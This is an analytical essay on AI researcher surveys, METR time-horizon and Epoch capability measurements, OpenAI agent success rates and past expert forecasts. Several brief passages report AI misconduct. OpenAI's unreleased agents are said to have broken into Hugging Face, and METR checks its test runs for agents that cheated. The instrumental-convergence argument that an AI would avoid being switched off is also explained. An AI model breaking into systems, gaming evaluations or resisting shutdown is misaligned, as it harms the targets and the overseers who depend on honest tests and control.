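In a later survey of more than 4,000 AI researchers, a team at University College London (UCL) asked whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible. Four in ten said no and 29 percent said yes, according to Tech Brew (2025). Someone who is happy with the current pace could also have said no, so this result may not show more support for a slowdown than AI Impacts found.

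A panel convened by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, surveyed 475 people about a stronger proposal and got a very different result. The proposal was to halt research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, until there was a way to control such systems fully. About 70 percent of respondents opposed it, according to the results published in March 2025.

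| Survey | What respondents judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023 | The best speed for humanity, if all projects changed speed equally | 35% slower, 27% current, 38% faster |
| UCL, 2025 | Whether people should develop AI as quickly as possible | 40% no, 29% yes |
| AAAI panel, 2025 | Halting AGI research until people can fully control the systems | About 70% opposed |
| Sandle's report, 2026 | Slowing or stopping frontier AI development | More than half in favour |

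The most common answers in the last three rows are consistent with one another. A researcher could dislike the idea of going as fast as possible, want companies to slow down somewhat, and oppose a halt that might never end because nobody knows whether full control is achievable.

About a third of respondents favoured slower progress in the first row and more than half did in the last, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the difference between the percentages doesn't measure how far opinion has moved. Some of the increase is probably real. Between the two surveys, AI models went from GPT-4 to systems that do a growing share of AI research, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company. Amodei also changed his mind over this period.

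### Who answers

Response bias arises when people who answer a survey hold different views on its subject from people who don't. Researchers who worry about AI may be more willing to fill in a long questionnaire about it than colleagues who find the worry silly. The bias could also run the other way, if the people most annoyed by the alarm are the most eager to object to it.

Its size is easy to work out if one knows how much likelier one side is to answer. Let *p* be the true share of researchers who want slower progress, and suppose they are *k* times as likely to answer as everyone else. The share among respondents, *s*, is then *kp* / (*kp* + 1 − *p*). Solving for the true share gives

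*p* = *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

| How likely supporters are to answer, compared with others | True share if 50% of respondents are supporters | True share if 35% of respondents are supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 67% | 52% |
| Equally likely | 50% | 35% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 40% | 26% |
| Twice as likely | 33% | 21% |

The last row would mean that about 25 percent of the people who wanted slower progress answered the 2023 survey, compared with 12 percent of the rest. The low response rate makes a gap that large possible, but it doesn't prove that there was any bias. AI Impacts also offered each respondent $50, which probably brought in some people with no strong feelings.

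The table suggests that a small majority of respondents in the November 2026 survey could easily be a minority among researchers as a whole. But support for some kind of slowdown would still not be rare. If half of the respondents were supporters, and supporters were five times as likely as others to answer, about one researcher in six would want a slowdown or a stop. This holds only if the organisers invited a fairly typical group of researchers.

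In 2012 and 2013, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to four groups, asking when there would be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence". They defined this as a machine that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

| Group | Invited | Answered | Median year for a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 43 (49%) | 2048 |
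| Participants in conferences on AGI | 111 | 72 (65%) | 2040 |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 250 | 26 (10%) | 2050 |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 100 | 29 (29%) | 2050 |

People who had attended a conference on AGI made up 20 percent of those invited but 42 percent of those who answered, and they gave the earliest date. Pooling all 170 answers therefore gives disproportionate weight to people who were already interested in the subject. The difference of ten years between that group and the most cited authors is modest, and all four groups were very uncertain, but one would expect people with a prior interest in AGI to give earlier dates.

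Müller and Bostrom's respondents also expected superintelligence within 30 years of high-level machine intelligence, and they put the chance that it would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. So the worry was common among people who studied the question more than a decade ago, well before ChatGPT.

### How wording changes the answer

A framing effect is a change in people's answers that comes from how someone puts the question, when the substance is the same. The 2023 survey contains a remarkable example. AI Impacts randomly gave respondents one of two descriptions of full automation:

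1. Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
2. Every occupation is fully automatable, meaning that machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

The combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance that by 2047 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but it did not give the same chance for every occupation until 2116, 69 years later. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines should be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task.

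Each respondent saw only one version, so the result doesn't require anyone to have contradicted themselves. The most likely explanation is that the two versions bring different things to mind. Before the question about all occupations, respondents considered particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. A machine doing a task is easy to picture, but picturing a world without human surgeons also means thinking about hospitals, patients and the law. AI Impacts told respondents to consider what would be feasible and ignore adoption, but some may have confused the two anyway. Confusion between capability and diffusion is also common in the public argument.

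The survey also asked for forecasts in two ways. Some respondents gave the year by which an event would have a 10, 50 or 90 percent chance of happening. Others gave the chance that it would happen within a set number of years, and their answers tended to imply later dates.

As a result, people can accurately cite the same survey as showing that AI researchers expect full automation before the middle of this century or in the next one. Neither date deserves much trust by itself, but changes between surveys that use the same wording are more informative. AI Impacts asked both questions in 2022 and 2023. Over that year, the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier, from 2060 to 2047, and the forecast for all occupations moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The 2023 survey covered more venues, but respondents from the old and new venues had similar opinions, so the earlier dates probably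 reflect a real change in researchers' expectations and not just a change in who was surveyed.

The questions about extinction had the same problem. The median respondent put the chance that future AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 5 percent. When the question specified that this would happen because people could not control advanced AI, the median was 10 percent. But losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Mentioning a mechanism probably made the danger easier to imagine.

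The 5 percent figure was widely reported, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the survey may have been biased towards an alarmist view. The higher answer to the more specific question gives that criticism some support. But more respondents wanted faster progress than slower progress, which would be unlikely in a sample full of alarmists. About 68 percent also thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes, such as extinction, a chance of at least 5 percent. Speakers in public debate tend to express only hope or only fear.

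### Whether current methods are enough

The best-known result of the AAAI panel's survey is that 76 percent of respondents thought scaling up current AI approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. Two thirds of the respondents worked in academia. Many other researchers therefore share LeCun's view that the field needs new ideas, even if few would put it as strongly.

The question behind this result was about a method and did not ask when AGI would arrive, though people sometimes cite the result as evidence that most experts think AGI is far away. Someone who expects researchers to find the missing ideas in two years would have given the same answer as someone who expects it to take 50. In the UCL survey, 51 percent said that AI research would inevitably lead to AGI and 24 percent disagreed, but Tech Brew points out that this question had no timeline either.

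What counts as "current approaches" also changes over time. In early 2025, companies had only recently begun to sell models that reason at length before answering, which they train largely by rewarding correct solutions. It isn't clear whether the respondents would regard the systems that proved major theorems in 2026 as scaled-up versions of what they knew or as products of the new ideas they thought necessary. The 76 percent figure becomes a less reliable guide to today's opinion with every new generation of models.

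Researchers were already sceptical of scaling in 2022, but they didn't know that their colleagues were too. That year, a group of language researchers surveyed their own field. People were eligible if they had co-authored at least two papers at its main venues in the previous three years, and 327 of them, about 5 percent, answered. Respondents gave their own views and guessed what share of their colleagues would agree with various statements.

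One statement was that scaling up existing techniques with the computing power and data that might exist this century would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17 percent of respondents agreed, but on average they guessed that 47 percent of researchers would.

Respondents probably guessed wrong because the enthusiasts for scaling ran the largest projects at the time and got the most attention for them. If people who attend the same conferences and read the same papers can be so mistaken about each other, an outsider who follows a few famous names is unlikely to guess correctly what a typical researcher believes. The error also shows that people in a majority can think they are in the minority, which may discourage them from speaking up. The majority may still be wrong about scaling. Language models have improved enormously since 2022, and much of that improvement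 came from the methods that most respondents thought insufficient.

In the same survey, 36 percent agreed that decisions made by AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed if the comparison had been less extreme, so some of the other 64 percent were also concerned about AI.

### What worries researchers, and why they disagree

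The UCL team also asked researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the answers, from people working in more than 90 countries, did not support the idea that researchers are fixated on a distant threat to human existence. The team found that researchers and the general public agreed surprisingly well about which risks mattered most, and differed more about AI's benefits.

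This result is compatible with the 2023 survey, in which the median researcher gave extinction a 5 percent chance, because the two questions measure different things. An open question measures what comes to mind first, while a question about probability measures what people say once somebody has raised the subject. A researcher who thinks AI has a 5 percent chance of ending humanity at some point, and is certain that it is spreading false information now, might well name false information when asked for one worry. The number of researchers who bring up extinction unprompted is therefore a poor measure of how many take it seriously, and the 5 percent figure does not show that they spend much time thinking about it.

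RAI UK adds that such answers are useful for understanding how people close to the technology perceive its risks, not for predicting what will happen. This limit is sensible because someone who has spent ten years making image recognition more accurate has no special training in estimating the chance that civilisation collapses.

In 2025, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to find out why experts disagree about extreme risks. He asked about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research, their objections to the field and their reactions to its arguments. The experts fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an agent that people may be unable to control.

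Of those surveyed, 78 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. That statement is fairly easy to accept, because it doesn't specify how likely the risks are or what anyone should do about them. But only 21 percent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones. This idea is central to the case for worry. Whether a system's goal is to cure a disease or win at chess, for example, it will do better if nobody switches it off and if it has more computing power.

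The experts least concerned about AI safety were also the least familiar with its basic concepts. Field concluded that people who want to communicate about AI safety should begin by explaining these concepts. This would help if unfamiliarity causes the lack of concern. But the lack of concern could easily cause the unfamiliarity, since people who think a danger is imaginary have little reason to read about it. A researcher's friends and colleagues could also influence both. A survey taken at one moment can't separate these explanations. Separating them would require explaining the concepts to a randomly chosen half of a group of researchers and seeing whether their opinions changed.

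Ignorance clearly doesn't explain all of the scepticism. LeCun argued about instrumental convergence in public with Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell in 2019. LeCun understood the idea but rejected it because he thought an AI would want to preserve itself only if people built it with that drive. Field found a tendency among the people he surveyed, and we can't infer any particular sceptic's reasons from it.

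### Interviews about automated AI research

Interviews can show the reasoning behind researchers' opinions, while questionnaires reveal little of it. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers to talk about AI that does AI research and interviewed the 25 who agreed. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes each.

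Seven of the 25 participants had written papers that turned up in the interviewers' searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion" or "AI automating ML research". Eight came from conference workshops on subjects such as AI agents for science and self-improving models. The other ten came through recommendations and through contacts at ML Alignment and Theory Scholars, a programme that trains AI safety researchers. The interviewers asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them, which should have made the group more varied.

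Seven participants worked at a frontier company and four had done so before. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two at nonprofits. The paper calls them leading researchers, but five of the nine academics were PhD students.

Each interview covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, then how companies and others would respond, and lastly risks and possible rules. Seventeen participants described a similar path, in which AI first helps people write code faster, then takes over parts of a research project while people set the direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One professor thought human workers would then be the bottleneck and that companies would try to remove them "by all means".

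The predictions diverged after that point. All but two of the 25 were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural consequence of automating AI research, but they disagreed widely about when and how fast it would happen.

According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research skills for themselves. The detailed count is less one-sided. Of the 20 people who gave a clear answer about models capable of AI research, ten expected companies to keep them internal, four expected a public release, and six thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The figure of 17 may include some people with mixed views, so ten of 20 is safer to quote.

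Twelve participants said a company might hold such a model back because releasing it would help competitors. Ten mentioned the shortage of computing power, because a company can't use the same chips to serve customers and to do research. One former frontier-company researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing power might do work worth $1,000,000 in researchers' salaries, which would make selling that computing power to the public a bad deal. On the other side, ten participants mentioned money as a reason to release the model. The founder of a startup argued that the companies have to show investors growing revenue, and that "holding a model back is expensive". Seven thought that a government might step in, and one of them imagined an FBI raid.

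Later events support these arguments. The models that broke into Hugging Face the following summer were unreleased, and the public learned what they could do only because OpenAI disclosed the incident.

Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their most common worries were that power would become concentrated and that progress would accelerate out of public view. Nearly all favoured measures to make companies more transparent. But even this unusually worried group was split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if a system crossed them. Some thought that certain remedies could be worse than the problem.

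### What 25 people can show

If the 25 had been a random sample of AI researchers, 20 out of 25 would have been decent evidence of a majority, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 61 to 91 percent. But Field and colleagues chose people for their interest in the subject, and 86 percent of those invited did not take part. If worried researchers were four times as likely as others to end up in the study, 80 percent of participants could share the worry even if only half of all researchers did. A factor of four is plausible because Field and colleagues recruited partly by searching for papers about intelligence explosions.

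The order of the conversation may have raised the number further, because participants had spent much of an hour talking about automated AI research before they ranked the risks. The UCL team began with only AI as the subject and found very different concerns.

The analysis also involved judgement. Field identified the themes himself after conducting the interviews. To count who expected what, the team gave Claude the transcripts one at a time and had it classify each person's position, with "unsure" as an option. Another reader might have classified a rambling answer differently, and in a group of 25, each changed classification moves the result by four percentage points.

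*What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026), a later account for general readers, describes researchers at the top AI companies as more worried about automating their own job than any other. That may be true, but it goes beyond the study, which included only seven people then working at such companies.

The interviews are much better evidence about which arguments researchers make. One participant is enough to show that a serious researcher holds a view, and 25 are enough to bring out most of the common views. Some participants could also describe from experience how companies make decisions. The interviewers kept participants anonymous and let them review their quotations, so they could speak more freely than Hinton felt able to while he was at Google. Even people with a particular interest in the subject disagreed about timing and rules, so it would be surprising if researchers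 as a whole agreed.

### Company and academic researchers

Field and colleagues also found that academics were more sceptical than researchers at frontier companies that automated research would lead to explosive growth. The other surveys offer some indirect support, as the respondents to the AAAI panel were mostly academics and most of them doubted that scaling could produce AGI.

The groups in the interview study are too small to measure the gap. With only nine academics, one person changing sides would move their result by 11 percentage points. As an invented example, suppose eight of the 11 current and former company researchers expected explosive growth, and four of the nine academics did. The gap would be 73 percent to 44 percent, but randomly dividing the same 12 believers and eight sceptics into groups of 11 and nine would produce a gap at least as large in the same direction about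 one time in five.

If the gap is real, it could have several causes. Company researchers use models that outsiders haven't seen, and they watch how much of the daily work those models take over. In the autumn of 2025, this could have put them some months ahead of outsiders in judging how fast AI was improving. People who already expect dramatic progress may also be more likely to join a frontier company. Finally, company researchers have money and status at stake, which could influence their judgement.

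Only the first explanation would be a reason to trust company researchers more, at least about current capabilities. Academics have their own reasons to prefer one answer, since university departments would have a smaller role if larger computers mattered more than new ideas. So we can't tell from the gap alone which side is closer to the truth.

Surveys that recruit published authors can miss researchers at frontier companies. AI Impacts sampled people who had recently published at major venues, and the survey of language researchers required two recent papers. Someone at a frontier company whose work is secret may not have published for years, and so would not be invited. If company researchers expect faster progress, these surveys will make the field look more sceptical than it is, and the error will grow as companies publish less.

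## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

Several organisations try to measure how fast AI is improving. METR times people on a set of tasks and then tests which of those tasks AI agents can do. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, combines the results of many tests into one index. OpenAI estimates how often AI agents finish the work its researchers give them. All three reported rapid improvement in 2026. But each measurement covers only certain kinds of work over a short period, so people who accept all the numbers can still disagree about AI's progress in other kinds of work and in the future.

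### How METR calculates a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that an AI system completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has clear instructions and a result that a computer can mark.
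2. It pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For the remaining tasks, it relies on estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and finds the point where the curve crosses 50 percent.

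The curve uses the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains, so going from one hour to two is the same size of step as going from ten to 20. If a task takes a person *t* hours and the model's horizon is *h* hours, then

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *k* measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose *h* is two hours and *k* is 1. The model then has a 50 percent chance on a two-hour task, 80 percent on a half-hour task and 20 percent on an eight-hour task.

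A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. People often misread it as how long the agent can work alone, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A single horizon figure also doesn't show how much an agent's success varies among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

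The people METR times also start without knowing the project. A two-hour task is therefore one that a new employee could do in two hours, and someone who knew the code well might need much less time.

### From 50 minutes to 27 hours

When Ziegler, Barnes, Chan and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months. At that rate, horizons grow tenfold each year, compared with a little more than threefold when they double every seven months.

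The difference in doubling time greatly affects forecasts. Going from 27 hours to a working month, or about 167 hours, takes 2.6 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would get there in about nine months, in late summer 2027. At the older rate, they would take about 18 months, until late spring 2028. *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* makes a similar calculation with four-month doublings and arrives at the end of 2027, though its writer jokingly calls such extrapolation irresponsible.

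METR has warned that the time horizons of the best models are very uncertain. In January it acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that the newest models could do all but a few of its older tasks, and in May it marked all measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that one model's horizon of about 12 hours had a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The new tasks should help, but longer tasks are expensive to time, since three human attempts at a single 167-hour task would take about 500 hours of paid work.

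The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (March 2026) estimated that correcting for errors in them might lower the leading models' horizons by about 30 percent, but it could not rule out a reduction as large as 60 percent or none at all. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis of the data by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler, found that a systematic error in the human times could raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version of that analysis.

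An error of that size would affect the forecast less than the choice of doubling time does. If the true horizon in November was 2.3 times higher than 27 hours, models would reach a working month in about five months instead of nine. If it was 2.3 times lower, they would take about 14 months, which is still sooner than a seven-month doubling time would give.

The estimated doubling time could still be biased if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger programmers, who finished them unusually quickly. In that case, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons may have grown even faster than METR reports. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data to check this.

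Doubling the time a task takes humans also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. The statistician William Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Among tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for the models, so extending a model's horizon from three minutes to 30 was much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons was therefore less impressive than it looked. This can't explain the rapid growth since early 2025, because the best models had already passed 30 minutes by then.

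### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models answer nearly everything correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's statistical model gives each AI model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *s*, which measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. It then finds the values that best fit all the known scores:

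expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*(*C* − *D*)))

Not every model has to take every test, because models that took both an easy benchmark and a hard one link the two.

Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 150 would score 50 percent, one with 164 would score 80 percent, and one with 178 would score 94 percent. Capability rises by 14 points each time, but the score rises first by 30 percentage points and then by only 14. Someone looking only at this benchmark would think progress had slowed by half.

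The best ECI score had been rising by roughly the same amount, fourteen points, each year since September 2024. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, Epoch AI reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174, beating the previous high of 169 set by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the earlier rate, a five-point gain would take about four months. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied the record a week later.

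Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two at the top of the index, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that the group expects of its staff.

### Research tasks that agents finish unaided

OpenAI measures real work more directly. Its November report, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents finished its researchers' tasks without human intervention. This is a demanding standard, since in OpenAI's September 2026 report with the same main title, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had needed at least one intervention.

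EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the November figures in the first two rows below. The last two rows are a rough calculation using a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the midpoint of each time band.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
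| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The implied task length at 50 percent success doubled about every five months, which is close to METR's rate. At 80 percent success it hardly grew, though this result is particularly uncertain because each curve has only two points. One reader of the report could conclude that agents are taking on much longer tasks, while another could conclude that people still can't rely on them for more than a quarter of an hour.

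Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. These differences make changes in the average success rate hard to interpret. Suppose researchers gave agents only these two kinds of work, and the share of monitoring rose from 20 to 40 percent. The average would rise from 36 to 47 percent even if the agents had not improved.

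OpenAI acknowledges that its figures do not isolate changes in capability. The figures could also understate the agents' improvement, because researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks to them, according to OpenAI's September report.

### From checkable tasks to open-ended work

Training by reward is easiest when a computer can check the results, which helps explain why many of AI's most impressive achievements in 2026 were in mathematics. In May, according to OpenAI's *Milestone* page, one of its models disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about how many pairs among a set of points can be the same distance apart. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Bauschard describes followed in November. Mathematicians can also find mistakes quickly, whereas checking the choice of a research direction takes longer. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half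 of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a large batch of results on 6 October and withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

METR's November update included some tasks that require this kind of judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's researchers had models design new tests of AI and found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI's researchers had similar complaints about their agents' judgement. They said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that the company's coding agent had helped produce key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

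In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks popular extrapolations from METR's data greatly overestimate what AI can do at work. He compares an estimated horizon of 26.7 hours in September, at 80 percent success, with what OpenAI and Google have published about their own use of AI. The estimate is 133 times OpenAI's horizon and 177 times Google's, which would put those at about 12 and 9 minutes.

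Naam is right that there is a large gap, but this comparison probably exaggerates it. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from ECI scores, and METR's own tests in November found horizons of up to 27 hours at only 50 percent success. A model's 80 percent horizon is always shorter than its 50 percent horizon. If *k* in METR's formula were 1, a model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would have an 80 percent horizon of less than seven. Some of the tasks researchers delegate may also be impossible, an objection Naam considers. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could succeed at no more than 80 percent.

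At 50 percent success, the calculation from OpenAI's figures gives 2.2 hours, about a twelfth of METR's 27 hours. This comparison is also rough, because OpenAI's tasks were messier and the two groups tested different sets of models. METR has found that agents perform substantially worse when it judges their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

The main question is whether AI's performance on open-ended work trails its performance on checkable tasks by a fixed amount of time or is falling further behind. METR has found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though the horizons differ in length. If horizons in open-ended research are one-twelfth as long but double just as often, they are 3.6 doublings behind, or about 13 months. Even a 100-fold gap would put them only two years behind. But if horizons in open-ended research double half as often, the gap will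 keep growing, and a model could have a horizon of months on checkable tasks and still be a poor judge of what to research.

Repeating METR's test-design task would help settle this. If its staff find many of the models' designs useful by the end of 2027, that would support those who expect progress on open-ended work to follow progress on checkable tasks. If models reach horizons of several hundred hours on checkable tasks and the staff still reject nearly every design, that would support Naam, as well as Kapoor and his colleagues, who see a growing gap between the two kinds of work.

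### Whether exponential growth will continue

According to METR, past growth in horizons fits an exponential curve much better than a straight line, but that doesn't show how long exponential growth will last. An S-shaped curve, which rises steeply and then flattens, looks almost exactly like an exponential at the beginning. METR has seen no sign of flattening, so it can't estimate where the curve would level off.

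It is not clear that "exponential" describes AI itself. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has equal units like a thermometer's, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. The time horizon rises exponentially, but the best ECI score for the same models rose in roughly a straight line over much of the same period. The claim that AI is improving exponentially is therefore meaningful only if the speaker says what is doubling. A forecast of "an AI that can do a month of programming" is still a definite prediction, whatever the scale.

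Growth may slow as reinforcement learning takes up more of the computing power used for training. It was a small part of training until recently, so companies could multiply the computing power they used for it without greatly increasing their total. Once it takes up a large share, they can increase it only about as fast as the total. *METR time horizons now 10x year* used this argument to predict slower growth in 2026 or 2027. The slowdown had not appeared in METR's November figure, which still showed growth of about tenfold a year.

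Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, expects the opposite. Cotra begins with METR's estimate that Anthropic's pace had roughly doubled, which has a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The argument then goes roughly like this:

1. Capability comes from better algorithms and more computing power. If AI helps only with the algorithms, these must be improving about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
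2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and experiments. If the two matter equally and the experiments don't speed up, researchers' work must have increased by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
3. Ideas get harder to find as progress speeds up, so the increase must now be larger still, perhaps ten times.
4. Better models will increase it further, and progress will accelerate again.

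Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which fits the third step surprisingly well. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, also sees no clear bottleneck.

The fourth step is the weakest, because a shortage of chips for experiments could limit how much automated researchers add. The evidence is also hard for outsiders to assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

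The next few measurements will not clearly show which of these views is right. The table shows how long models would take to reach longer tasks if they start from a 27-hour horizon and the first doubling takes 3.6 months.

| Later doublings | One working month | One working year | 14 working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each 20% shorter than the last | 8 months | 13 months | 16 months |
| All the same length | 9 months | 22 months | 36 months |
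| Each 20% longer than the last | 11 months | 38 months | 93 months |

For tasks that take a person a working month, the dates on all three paths are within about three months of one another, and an error in the human times could easily hide the difference. For tasks that take 14 working years, the dates differ by more than six years. People can therefore agree about what AI will do next summer but disagree widely about the next decade.

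The doubling time is more informative than any single milestone. A doubling time well below 3.6 months in 2027 across several companies' models would support Cotra's view. If it rises back towards seven months as reinforcement learning takes up more of the companies' computing power, the recent speed-up was probably temporary.

### Economic effects

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that computers passed the popular version of the Turing test, in which a machine must converse like a person, yet "not much about the world changed". If models can do tasks that take skilled people a day or more, one might expect large effects on the economy. People disagree about why such effects have been hard to see.

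On the normal-technology account, organisations simply need time to adopt AI. Another possibility is that test results overstate how useful models are in practice. For example, experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools in METR's 2025 trial, although those tools were far weaker than today's. A third possibility is that AI speeds up only part of each job. If it makes half of a researcher's work ten times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the job takes 55 percent as long, so the researcher becomes only about 1.8 times as productive.

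Measurements from AI companies are useful because these companies have the best models and few barriers to using them. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Asked hypothetically in a company survey, the median researcher would have given up 40 percent of their team's staff to keep the best agents. But the first figure is a cost and the second an opinion, so neither directly measures progress. The September report found that researchers were running more experiments than ever, but the company's computing power had also grown. OpenAI expects overall progress to rise less than these figures do, because the work that AI can't do becomes the bottleneck.

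Comparing industries would help distinguish between the explanations. If slow adoption is the main obstacle, output per worker should rise sharply in new software firms, which have few old habits and little regulation, long before it does in hospitals. If the tests overstate what models can do, even those firms will gain little. If capable AI can overcome the barriers to adoption by itself, hospitals and banks should follow within a few years. National productivity figures average all these organisations together, so the answer will probably appear there later than almost anywhere else.

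## How past forecasts by experts turned out

People have been predicting AI since the 1950s, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Those forecasts can be checked, unlike forecasts for the 2030s. *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, reviewed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like older predictions that had already failed. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

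People who thought human-level AI was centuries away had little reason to publish a date, so the collection of past forecasts probably contains too many early dates. The old failures show that understanding how AI works did not enable people to predict when it would reach human level, but they don't show that today's early dates are wrong. More recently, researchers have asked experts for probabilities on questions with clear deadlines, which lets them score forecasts from both sides of the argument.

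### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters to forecast threats to humanity. The experts worked on subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. The superforecasters had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments, which mostly covered politics and economics up to two years ahead.

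Participants first forecast alone, then with a team from their own group, and then in a team that mixed the two groups. Finally, they read another team's arguments and could revise their answers. The Institute offered money for persuasive written arguments and for accuracy. It could not wait until 2100 to reward people for being right, so for distant dates it also had them predict one another's forecasts, and rewarded those who came closest. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the Institute, gives these median forecasts:

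| | AI specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes human extinction, by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |

The specialists' estimate of the risk of extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters'. In a survey after the tournament, participants also estimated the risk assuming that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose to 1 percent and the specialists' to 6 percent, so their disagreement was not only about when powerful AI would arrive.

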